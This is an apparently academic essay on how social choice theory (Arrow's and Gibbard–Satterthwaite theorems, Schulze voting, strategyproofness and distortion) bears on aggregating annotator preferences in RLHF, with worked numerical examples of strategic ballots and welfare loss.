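In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken IIA in a different way. Suppose X defeats Y in one profile. Their condition, Coherent IIA, requires X to defeat Y in any other profile where each voter ranks the two in the same order as in the first, unless the other profile has new or stronger majority cycles involving X and Y. In that case X need not defeat Y, but Y still may not defeat X. They prove that among all the rules that meet this condition and five others that are more familiar, Split Cycle settles the most pairs.

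The nine annotators' rankings show the difference. When B is at the bottom of every ranking, C defeats A under Split Cycle. In the original profile, Split Cycle has A defeating B and B defeating C, but neither A nor C defeats the other. The same change in B's position reverses the Schulze order from C above A to A above C.

Holliday and Pacuit explain that weakening IIA in this way is not enough to avoid Arrow-style results. They also have to drop the requirement that defeats form an ordering. Here, A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C. A reward model cannot represent this pattern, because any rewards that respect the two defeats satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) and therefore rank A above C. Training then reintroduces the reversal that Split Cycle avoided.

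### Giving up transitive ties

Arrow's ordering condition requires ties as well as strict preferences to be transitive. If A ties with C and C ties with B, A must tie with B. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that the five conditions become compatible if only strict preferences have to be transitive.

The rules this allows are unattractive. Allan Gibbard proved that each of them is an oligarchy, meaning that some group of annotators ranks X above Y whenever all its members prefer X, and X never ranks above Y if any member strictly prefers Y. A dictatorship is the case where the group has one member. Including every annotator is fairer but produces few strict rankings to train on. If 90 per cent of a large population prefer X to Y, a random panel of 15 will be unanimous for X only 21 per cent of the time, and a single dissenter produces a tie. The nine annotators are not unanimous about any pair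 of responses, so all three responses tie.

The basic Schulze order, before tie-breaking, has this weaker kind of transitivity. Gibbard's result implies that it must still violate IIA, because no annotator on a panel of three or more has a veto. A reward model could not relax transitivity this way anyway, because its scores are numbers and equality between numbers is transitive.

### Asking how much, and comparing the answers

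Arrow allowed rules to use only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Asking annotators for numbers instead avoids his theorem only if the numbers are comparable between people, as Sen proved.

Suppose each annotator reports utilities on a private scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. One gives A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, and another gives A 0 and C 3. The sum favours C by 3 to 1. If the first annotator had used a unit a tenth of the size, they would have reported the same preferences as 10 and 0, and the sum would favour A by 10 to 3. A rule whose result doesn't depend on these arbitrary choices therefore cannot use the sum.

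IIA then removes the remaining information about how strongly each annotator prefers one response to another. When the rule compares A and C, it may use only each annotator's scores for those two responses. Changing the zero and unit of an annotator's scale can turn those two scores into any other two in the same order, so they show only which response the annotator prefers. A third response's score would show whether the gap between A and C is large by that annotator's own standards, but IIA forbids using it. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

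If the units are comparable, the theorem no longer applies, and adding utilities meets all the remaining conditions. But the comparison is hard to justify. A developer could fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each annotator and average the results, but the unit of each reward depends on how consistently that annotator chooses. Averaging would therefore give more weight to a consistent annotator with mild preferences than to an inconsistent one with strong preferences.

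Grades require less information from annotators than full utilities do. Suppose annotators grade each response as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the rule ranks responses by their median grade. With an odd number of annotators, at least three, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. A response's median doesn't depend on any other response, so deleting B cannot change how A and C rank against each other. Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left out this possibility.

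Median grading can overrule a majority even when there are only two responses. If three annotators grade A excellent, acceptable and terrible, and B good, poor and excellent, two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher median. Median grading also requires annotators to mean the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. If annotators grade more generously after reading a terrible response, the comparison between two other responses can again depend on whether the terrible one was included, which grading was meant to prevent.

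### What the theorem implies for AI

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems while treating all annotators equally. But the theorem shows that no rule can satisfy a particular set of conditions together; it does not concern uniqueness. Many rules still treat annotators equally and respect unanimity, and the developer's problem is having to choose among them.

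Equal-treatment rules can produce an answer, but different rules can produce different answers, as Mishra's own illustration shows. In it, 30 per cent of annotators rank three options A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. B wins if we count only first choices. If we instead eliminate C, which has the fewest first choices, A beats B by 55 to 45. (The paper attributes these two winners to the wrong rules.) The majorities form a cycle whose weakest link is A's 55–45 win over B, so the Schulze method ranks B first, then C, then A.

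The stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, rests on Sen's 1970 theorem. It shows that no rule can respect unanimity on every profile while also guaranteeing at least two people that their own preference will prevail on a private matter. In Mishra's example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, or the matter is complicated. One ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist.

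As printed, the example contains no conflict. The private rights put "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", and the only preference the two annotators share is for "complicated" over "fascist". The second annotator's ranking satisfies all of these. There would be a conflict if the second annotator instead ranked the statements "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", from best to worst. Both annotators would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", which forms a cycle with the two private rights.

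Sen's theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that an RLHF system will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows that some preference profiles create a conflict, not that every user loses something on the profile that actually occurs. Even without the theorem, it is clear that if two users want opposite answers to the same prompt and must get the same one, at least one will be disappointed. Mishra's practical proposals, to disclose the voting rule and to build systems for narrower groups, remain reasonable.

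Dai and Fleisig call it naive to read Arrow even more broadly, as showing that decisions based on the public's preferences are untenable. They argue that which conditions are desirable depends on the decision. An and Du add that results like Arrow's usually describe the worst case and can be too pessimistic about realistic data.

Rules also differ in when they can violate IIA. The Schulze method can do so only if at least one of the two profiles contains a majority cycle or a tied vote. Otherwise it returns the majority order for both profiles, and that order depends only on the votes for each pair. The Borda count can violate IIA even without a cycle. For the five annotators whose Condorcet winner loses under Borda, the Borda count puts B first. If the two who rank B > C > A move C to the bottom, A takes first place, although no one has changed their ranking of A against B. On data without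 cycles or ties, a Schulze order therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, while ordinary reward fitting does not. Small panels weaken this advantage because they produce many false cycles.

### Whether independence is worth wanting

Much of IIA's appeal comes from the word "irrelevant". Gerry Mackie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that the word has two meanings. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore because Lincoln was not on the ballot. Ralph Nader was on the ballot, but IIA excludes opinions of him too. When A, B and C form a cycle, the votes on B are evidence about A and C, which is why the Schulze method counts indirect paths.

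The objection is even stronger if annotators are making noisy estimates of a shared standard. Comparisons with B then help estimate where both A and C fall on that standard, so ignoring them would waste data. Reward modelling depends on such indirect evidence because a typical annotator never compares most pairs.

One argument for IIA is that it protects elections from spoilers, to which some common ways of collecting preferences are vulnerable. In an example that Maskin bases on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Kasich beats Trump head to head by 60 to 40, but Trump has the most first choices because Rubio takes the 25 per cent that would otherwise go to Kasich.

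Suppose these voters are annotators who pick only the best of three responses, much as Community Alignment's annotators pick the best of four. Each pick counts as a win over both of the others. The Rubio voters' preference for Kasich over Trump isn't recorded, so Trump beats Kasich 40 to 35. A Schulze order computed from these picks would put Trump first, while one computed from full rankings would put Kasich first. Condorcet consistency therefore doesn't prevent a spoiler effect caused by how the votes are collected.

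The more basic reason to care about IIA is that reward modelling has no fixed list of candidates. An election does, so a rule that violates IIA still gives one order for the candidates on the ballot. In reward modelling, such a rule can make the order of responses A and C depend on which other responses are sampled. The annotators' preferences alone then don't determine that order, and whoever controls the sampling can influence it without changing any votes.

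IIA is therefore too strict to impose on a rule, since it would make the rule ignore useful evidence and no acceptable rule can meet it, but the dependence on other responses that it forbids is still worth measuring. A developer can delete each response in turn, recompute the Schulze order, and record how often the remaining responses change places. With eight responses per prompt, this takes eight extra calculations and no extra labels. Mishra suggests that developers publish their voting rule in a model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. For a rule that violates IIA, the card would also need to describe how the developer sampled the responses.

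## Strategic annotators and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Whoever samples the responses can change a Schulze order without changing a vote. Annotators can also change it by misreporting their preferences, though every example so far has assumed that they report honestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that few rules are strategyproof.

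### The theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, two years later, proved the result independently. Suppose a rule takes a ranking from each annotator, accepts every possible profile, and picks one winning response without using chance. If at least three responses can win, then one of two things is true:

- The rule has a dictator, an annotator whose first choice always wins.
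- On some profile, an annotator can get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

With only two possible winners, majority voting escapes the theorem, because a false vote can only help the response that the annotator likes less.

Asking annotators for something other than rankings doesn't prevent strategic submissions. Gibbard's original theorem covers any procedure that doesn't involve chance, whether annotators submit pairwise labels, grades or anything else. Unless the procedure has a dictator or fewer than three possible outcomes, some annotator's best submission depends on what the others submit. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) likewise find in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* that voting rules that ask for strength of preference cannot be strategyproof.

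A reward model's winner is the response with the highest reward. The theorem doesn't directly cover the rest of the order, because we can't infer from annotators' rankings of responses how they would compare two complete orders. For example, annotators may differ in whether they care if the third and fourth responses change places. If annotators care only about which response comes first, the theorem applies to any rule that produces the order.

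### Why it follows from Arrow's theorem

*Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's. The proof starts with a strategyproof rule under which every response can win.

1. Suppose one annotator submits a different ranking and the winner changes from X to Y. The old ranking must put X above Y, or an annotator who sincerely held it would gain by switching. The new ranking must put Y above X, or an annotator who sincerely held it would gain by switching back. So Y can replace X only by overtaking it on someone's ballot.
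2. Use the rule to build a collective ranking. To compare X and Y, move both to the top of every ballot, keep their order, and see which one wins.
3. This ranking satisfies unanimity, and a similar argument shows that it has no cycles. It also satisfies IIA. With X and Y on top, reshuffling the responses below them lets nothing overtake the winner, so by step 1 the winner stays the same.
4. By Arrow's theorem the ranking has a dictator, and that annotator's first choice always wins.

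The Schulze method fails the condition in step 1. In the example with 25 annotators, C replaced A as the winner when two of them swapped B and C, although C did not move above A on any ballot. The reverse swap is a successful manipulation, since two annotators who sincerely rank D > A > C > B can make A win instead of C by moving C to the bottom of their ballots.

### Misreporting under the Schulze method

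In the original nine-annotator example, four rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. The Schulze method puts A first. The three who put A last can get a better result by reporting C > B > A. C then beats both A and B by 5 to 4 and wins, which gives the three their second choice instead of their last. The four who prefer A cannot prevent this by changing their own ballots, because five of the nine ballots now have C first.

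| How many of the three report C > B > A | Margin of B over C | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 1 | A and C tie |
| 3 | −1 | C |

Each of them only has to reverse one comparison, B against C. The resulting ballots contain no cycle, so the developer sees a Condorcet winner and nothing suspicious.

The row with two misreports is the profile discussed earlier in which C ties with both A and B. Suppose those nine rankings are sincere and the developer breaks ties in favour of A. The one annotator who ranks B > C > A can then single-handedly make C win by reporting C > B > A, which is the kind of opportunity the theorem guarantees.

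Groups don't need much coordination either. If only one or two of the original three misreport, they lose nothing, because their last choice was already winning. Slinko and White (2008) prove in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* that every non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners sometimes offers a voter a safe misreport, meaning one that may help the voter and cannot hurt them, however many like-minded voters do the same. A campaign could therefore publish one recommended ballot without worrying about how many supporters use it.

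A Condorcet winner is harder to defeat by strategic voting. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner on honest ballots and a group prefers Y. Every member already ranks Y above X, so they cannot give Y more votes against X, and X still beats Y whatever they report. They can succeed only by creating a cycle or a tie. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if any voting rule is strategyproof, even against coalitions, and satisfies IIA and four other basic conditions on a given set of allowed preferences, then majority rule is the only one that does. Single-peaked preferences with an odd number of voters are one such case.

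However, the guarantee requires the ballots to be single-peaked, not just the sincere preferences. Suppose nine people judge a short response S, a medium one M and a long one L:

- 4 annotators rank S > M > L
- 3 annotators rank M > S > L
- 2 annotators rank L > M > S

These preferences are single-peaked, and M is the Condorcet winner, beating S by 5 to 4 and L by 7 to 2. If the first four report S > L > M, L beats M by 6 to 3. M's narrow win over S is then the weakest link in a cycle, and the Schulze method puts S first. If M's three supporters respond by reporting M > L > S, L beats both M and S and wins, even though seven of the nine sincerely rank it last.

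Ordinary reward fitting is no safer from manipulation. In the five-annotator example where A is the Condorcet winner but B wins under Borda, B has 7 points and A has 6. If two of the three annotators who rank A > B > C instead report A > C > B, B drops to 5 points and A wins. This manipulation doesn't require a majority cycle. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) describes Condorcet-consistent rules as less susceptible to strategic manipulation than Borda.

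### When taking part backfires

Sometimes an annotator does best by not voting at all. Take ten annotators and four responses:

- 3 annotators rank B > D > C > A
- 3 annotators rank C > A > B > D
- 2 annotators rank A > B > D > C
- 2 annotators rank D > C > A > B

A beats B by a margin of 4, B beats D by 6, D beats C by 4, and C beats A by 6. The other two pairs tie. Under the Schulze method, B and C tie for first place.

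Now an eleventh annotator joins and ranks A > B > C > D. This vote strengthens A's win over B, which is part of C's path to B, and weakens D's win over C, which is part of B's path to C. C's path now has strength 5 and B's has strength 3, so C wins outright. The new annotator prefers B to C and would have been better off not voting, unless the developer always breaks the tie between B and C in favor of C. In that case, an eleventh annotator who ranks D > C > B > A would be worse off for joining, because their vote makes B the winner.

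This is the *no-show paradox*. Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet-consistent rule is subject to it when there are at least four candidates and at least 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to show that the exact threshold is 12 voters. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, they found a Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids the paradox. The rule is a table that lists the winner for each of about 1.2 million sets of margins.

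Their impossibility proof can start from the ten annotators above. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule never makes anyone worse off for taking part. Swapping A with D and B with C gives the same set of rankings, so we can assume that A or B wins.

1. Two annotators who rank A > B > C > D join. They cannot lose by joining, so A or B still wins.
2. Suppose A wins. Two of those who rank B > D > C > A leave. They put A last, so A must still win, or they would have been better off absent from the start. An annotator who ranks A > C > D > B joins, and again A must still win. But C now beats every rival by 6 to 5.
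3. Suppose instead that B wins after step 1. One annotator who ranks D > C > A > B leaves, and B still wins. Two who rank C > A > B > D leave. They put only D below B, so the winner is now B or D.
4. If it is B, two annotators who rank B > A > D > C join, and B must still win. But A now beats every rival.
5. If it is D, one annotator who ranks A > B > C > D leaves and three who rank D > C > B > A join, and D must still win. But B now beats every rival.

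Every case leads to a contradiction, using a panel of at most 12 members. Randomizing the rule doesn't raise this threshold if taking part must never reduce anyone's expected utility.

With three responses, Schulze avoids the no-show paradox if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Moulin proved this for minimax, which picks the same winners as Schulze when there are only three responses. Borda avoids the paradox with any number of responses, because each ballot gives a response at least as many points as any response ranked below it.

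The paradox matters even if nobody behaves strategically. A developer who recruits more members of an under-represented group to represent their views better could cause the response that group prefers to lose.

### How hard it is to find a false ballot

In the late 1980s, computer scientists suggested that a rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful misreport took too long. For many rules, finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) lists minimax, ranked pairs and Borda among these rules.

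The Schulze method lacks even this protection. Gaspers and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that any number of manipulators can use. Manipulators who only want their favourite to tie for first place can all submit the same ballot, but *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) shows that they may need different ballots to make it the only winner. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2018) shows that manipulation can still be computed efficiently when votes have unequal weights, which a developer might use to give reliable annotators more influence.

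For a single annotator, Parkes and Xia give a simpler test that uses the path strengths computed from everyone else's ballots. The annotator can make X the only winner if no rival has a stronger path to X than X has to that rival. In the tie example, the other eight ballots give paths of strength 0 in both directions between C and each rival, so the lone annotator can make C win.

Ranked pairs would be little better for annotation. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) calls its resistance to manipulation fragile, because the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. Eight responses have only 40,320 possible rankings. An annotator who knew the other ballots could test all of them under the Schulze method with about 13.5 million path checks, which would take a computer seconds.

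Gaspers and colleagues point out that the efficient algorithm also has an honest use. A developer can treat the annotators who haven't yet voted as a coalition and check whether they could still change the winner. If they can't, and only the top response matters, the developer can stop paying for labels on that prompt.

### Policies that leave the choice to chance

A language model doesn't always give the same answer. It writes each response with some probability, so the theorem for rules without chance doesn't strictly cover it. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extends the analysis to rules that turn strict rankings into probabilities. A misreport now succeeds if it raises the annotator's expected utility. Gibbard gives two simple strategyproof examples:

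- Draw one ballot at random and choose the response it ranks first. This is a *random dictatorship*.
- Draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them.

In the second example, a false vote matters only if that pair comes up, and then it can only hurt the person who cast it. Gibbard proves that every strategyproof rule is, like these examples, a lottery over simpler rules that either count just one annotator's ballot or restrict the result to a fixed pair of responses. If the rule must also never choose a response when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, only random dictatorships remain.

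With the nine annotators, a random dictatorship chooses A with probability 44 per cent, B with 33 per cent and C with 22 per cent. If the three who rank B > C > A reported C > B > A, they would only move all of B's probability to C, their second choice. Gibbard called such lotteries "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. They are less strange for a language model, which may answer the same prompt thousands of times.

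Without ties, the random-pair rule gives each response a probability proportional to its Copeland score. If a randomly drawn annotator, rather than a majority, decides the pair, the probabilities are proportional to Borda scores and the rule is still strategyproof. With the five annotators' rankings, this second rule would give responses A, B and C probabilities of 40, 47 and 13 per cent. Annotators gain a reason to misreport when training pushes the policy further towards the highest-scoring response.

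Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, measured the effect of such misreporting. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and let everyone with the same favourite misreport together. This raised the favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF without a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which always picks the Borda winner, and by 1.2 points under Nash learning. They did not test the Schulze method.

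They also prove that pairwise vote shares aren't enough to run a random dictatorship. Suppose one panel has two annotators, who rank A > B > C and C > B > A, and another has two who rank B > A > C and C > A > B. Every pair ties on both panels, but the first choices are A and C on the first and B and C on the second. A developer who keeps only the margins needed for a Schulze order therefore can't switch to random dictatorship later.

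### Training rewards that resist exaggeration

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who want to influence the final policy. Each annotator's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and a strategic annotator labels pairs as if the weights were different. The researchers show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences encourage this misreporting.

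One of these methods fits a reward for each annotator and adds the rewards. Suppose response A has features (½, ½) and B has (¾, 0). The first annotator values only the first feature, and the second values only the second. A wins with a total of 1 against ¾, and the first annotator gets ½. If this annotator claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. The first annotator then gets ¾ and the second gets nothing. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

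Full protection against strategic annotators can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or 1 per cent with 100 annotators.

Their alternative, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, along with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five annotators give length weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3, the median is 0.5. If the last one claims a weight of 30, the median stays at 0.5, while the average rises from 0.3 to 5.7.

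With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most that an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the features well. The policy's shortfall from the best average welfare is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term is the loss from using medians instead of averages, and the second comes from estimation error. Ignoring constants, with 100 annotators and just ten features, the second term falls below 1 only when each annotator supplies more than 100,000 comparisons. The median annotator in Community Alignment supplied 67. The guarantee also assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, but features such as thoroughness and length usually rise together. The method is therefore more useful as evidence that medians can reduce the effect of exaggeration than as a practical tool for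 language models.

### Voting on each choice separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find strategyproof rules by treating deployment as a long series of choices between two responses. Let α be the difference between the two responses' features, θ the model's weights and σ the logistic function. The model's *impact* is the average over all choices of

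α · (σ(α·θ) − ½).

An annotator's welfare, measured against choosing by coin toss, is the product of their own weights and the impact. Since welfare adds up across choices, the developer can hold a separate vote on each one. Honest voting is then always best, as long as the rule counts only which side each person takes and extra votes never hurt a side. If the model follows each side in proportion to its votes, this is equivalent to a random dictatorship. A single set of weights can reproduce the effect on everyone's welfare to any desired accuracy.

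With a separate majority vote on each pair, the three who rank B > C > A would gain nothing by reporting C > B > A. The model would choose C over B, which they don't want, and its choice between A and C would stay the same. But the model would also follow majorities that form a cycle. If the three choices are equally common, the gains and losses cancel, and nobody does better than under coin tosses. The Schulze method avoids the cycle by ranking the responses, but to do so it lets votes on B and C affect the order of A and C, which creates the opportunity to misreport.

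Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels is strategyproof if annotators make no errors and deployment presents the same choices as training. Kleine Buening and colleagues' findings differ because they examined methods that estimate each person's reward separately, where exaggeration can affect the result. Pooled labels record only which option each person chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model gives answers in proportion to their fitted probabilities. Policy training usually favours the highest-reward answers more strongly than this, and Kim and colleagues' film experiment shows that annotators can then gain by misreporting.

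Voting choice by choice also requires people's preferences about different choices to be independent. *Aggregation* warns that they often aren't. Someone might accept either of two political slants but object to a model that switches between them.

A random dictatorship can be arbitrarily far from the best total welfare, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on four datasets, which cover choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and, in Community Alignment, chatbot answers by 2,387 annotators. The loss was limited on all four, and smaller where majorities were larger. In Community Alignment, though, both random dictatorship and the policy that maximised total welfare left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. The experiments treat recorded choices as sincere, so they measure the welfare lost by requiring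 strategyproofness, not how much misreporting it would prevent.

### Who has a reason to misreport

Strategic labeling is probably a small danger with paid contractors. A contractor who labels thousands of prompts and will never use most of the answers has little reason to steer them. Fatigue and haste are more likely problems. Contractors also don't normally see one another's labels, so it is hard for them to know which false ballot would help.

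An annotator who alone judges a prompt is its dictator and can determine the resulting ranking by answering honestly. HH's annotators supplied nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so a biased one would have had real influence without misreporting. Replacing single annotators with panels and a Schulze vote reduces this influence but creates the opportunities for misreporting described above.

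Random assignment limits those opportunities. If an organised group makes up 10 per cent of a large pool and the developer draws panels of 15 at random, the group will hold at least a third of the seats on only about 1.3 per cent of panels. But if members can choose which prompts to judge, they can fill the panels they care about.

The threat is therefore most serious in open consultations, especially on contested political or religious prompts, where participants care about the result and can organise. Community Notes, in which volunteers rate notes that add context to social media posts, illustrates one possible defence. *Aggregation* describes the system as estimating each note's quality separately from how well the note fits each rater's outlook. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so a one-sided campaign achieves less. Raters could still pass as members of the other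 side by building up a false rating history.

Strategyproofness doesn't protect against fake accounts. Someone who controls 50 accounts can submit the same sincere ranking from all of them, and any rule that treats annotators equally will count it 50 times. An open consultation has to verify its participants before its voting rule can offer much protection.

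## What a majority ranking leaves out, and the alternatives to a single order

Even when annotators are verified and honest, a ballot records only which response they prefer, not how strongly. A majority that barely cares can therefore outvote a minority that cares a great deal.

### A slight majority and a strong minority

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, and we know each annotator's utility, the value they get from a response on a scale from 0 to 1:

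- 51 annotators value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45
- 49 annotators value A at 0 and B at 1

A wins 51 to 49. With only two responses, the Schulze method, ranked pairs, Copeland, Kemeny and Borda all follow the majority and choose A. But A's total utility is 28.05 and B's is 71.95.

The developer can't tell from the ballots whether the majority's choice has the higher total value. If the 51 valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 49 valued A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, the vote would still be 51 to 49, but A would have the higher total, 73.05 to 26.95.

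These totals assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which Arrow doubted, and that the total is the right goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) calls this utilitarian standard "justified under widely accepted axioms", but there are others, such as multiplying utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the product is higher for the first response. Both standards need information about how strongly people hold their preferences.

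### What inconsistent choices reveal

Annotators' errors can supply some of this information. Suppose each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that annotator's utility, σ is the logistic function, and β measures how sharply choices track utility. With β = 5, the 51 annotators with a mild preference would choose A only 62 per cent of the time, while the other 49 would choose B 99 per cent of the time. A's expected vote share falls to 32 per cent, and the majority rule picks B. A regains its majority only when β exceeds about 39, where annotators choose the option they prefer about 98 per cent of the time even if the utilities differ by only 0.1.

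Vote shares still don't identify total welfare. Halpern and colleagues explain that different sets of utilities can produce the same vote shares unless the link between utility and choice is a straight line. For example, take β = 5 and two groups:

- 31.9 per cent of people value B at 1 and A at 0
- 68.1 per cent value A at 0.2 and B at 0

The expected vote is an exact tie, although B's average utility is 0.32 and A's is 0.14. Swapping A and B throughout would also give a tie, so the developer could not determine which response is better even with unlimited votes from different people.

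More answers from each person could show that B's supporters are more committed. If everyone judged this pair three times with independent errors, 33 per cent would choose B every time and 27 per cent would choose A every time. Two answers to the same question would not be enough here, because equal numbers would choose A twice and B twice.

People remember their earlier answers, so the extra questions should cover different pairs. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator can reveal the full mix of preferences in a population, if rewards depend simply on known features and some other conditions hold. Under suitable assumptions, asking annotators to choose the best of three responses can also provide enough information. To use these results, a developer must keep each annotator's answers together, because a table of majority margins doesn't show which answers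 came from the same person.

Halpern and colleagues point to research suggesting that the time someone takes to choose also carries information about the strength of their preference. Labelling software could easily record this time, but long or difficult responses take more time to read, so a slow choice doesn't necessarily mean a weak preference.

### Measuring the loss

*Distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare that a rule achieves from limited information. In the 51–49 example, the ratio is 71.95/28.05, or about 2.6. If each person's two utilities add up to 1, the ratio for majority voting never exceeds 3.

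With more responses, distortion may have no limit. Suppose three annotators each have a different favourite, worth almost 1 to them, and all rank W second, though it is worth almost nothing to any of them. W beats each favourite by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner, but its total utility can be as close to zero as we like. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that Borda and all Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion when votes contain no errors. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) adds that every deterministic rule has infinite distortion without any assumptions about utilities.

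The classic measure also produces an odd result when each voter's utilities add up to 1. The best deterministic rule is then to count only first choices, the method most exposed to spoilers. Gölz and colleagues therefore study users who choose according to personal Bradley–Terry models, with utilities between 0 and 1.

Their bounds follow from one inequality. Write U(y) for the average utility of y, p(y, z) for the expected share of votes for y over z, and s for σ(β) − ½. Then

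s·U(y) − (β/4)·U(z) ≤ p(y, z) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·U(y) − s·U(z).

The logistic curve is steepest when two utilities are equal, and its slope there is β/4. Its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is only s. Small differences in utility therefore sway more votes per unit than large ones, and the distortion comes from the ratio of the two slopes,

D = (β/4) / s.

If y doesn't lose to z, then p(y, z) is at least ½, and the right-hand side of the inequality implies that U(z) is at most D times U(y). For large β, D is close to β/2.

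Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee distortion below D when there are many responses. The tied example above shows why. If every contest is a tie but one of the many responses has a few committed supporters, a method can only guess which one. Nash learning, explained below with lotteries, achieves D exactly. They also show that Bradley–Terry fitting without a Kullback–Leibler penalty has distortion of at least about β for large β and at most D².

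*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves an upper bound of 2D for both Borda and Copeland. For Borda, this is lower than the previous bound when β is above about 3.8.

### A bound for the Schulze winner

Neither paper gives an upper bound for the Schulze method, but the inequality yields one. Let W be the Schulze winner and X the response with the highest average utility. If W beats or ties X, the ratio is at most D. If X beats W, the Schulze method can choose W only if W has a path to X at least as strong as X's direct win. W must therefore beat the first response on that path, Z, by at least as much as X beats W:

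s·U(X) − (β/4)·U(W) ≤ p(X, W) − ½ ≤ p(W, Z) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·U(W).

So U(X) is at most 2D times U(W), however long the path is. The argument also applies to ranked pairs, because the ranked-pairs winner has a path of this kind to every response that beats it.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0.1 more | Nash learning | Bradley–Terry fitting, at most | Schulze winner, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
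| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The Schulze method can't match Nash learning in every case. For large β, Alipour and Goyal construct a cycle on which any deterministic rule that uses rounded margins can have distortion of about 0.62β. Slightly narrowing one majority in the cycle gives the same lower bound for the Schulze method with exact margins. When there is a Condorcet winner, though, the Schulze method chooses it and the ratio is at most D, so the extra loss can come only from cycles.

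These guarantees cover only the top-ranked response. They are also stated as ratios of welfare, although voters respond to differences, a mismatch that Alipour and Goyal acknowledge. Ratios can make a small absolute loss look severe. If everyone values X at 0.1 and Y at 0.01, X is ten times as good, but the difference is only 0.09, so Y still gets 39 per cent of the votes when β = 5.

### When comparisons and policy don't match

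Ordinary reward fitting can do much worse when training must keep the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. A version of their example has β = 10 and three responses:

- 99 per cent of users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0
- 1 per cent value B at 1 and the other two at 0

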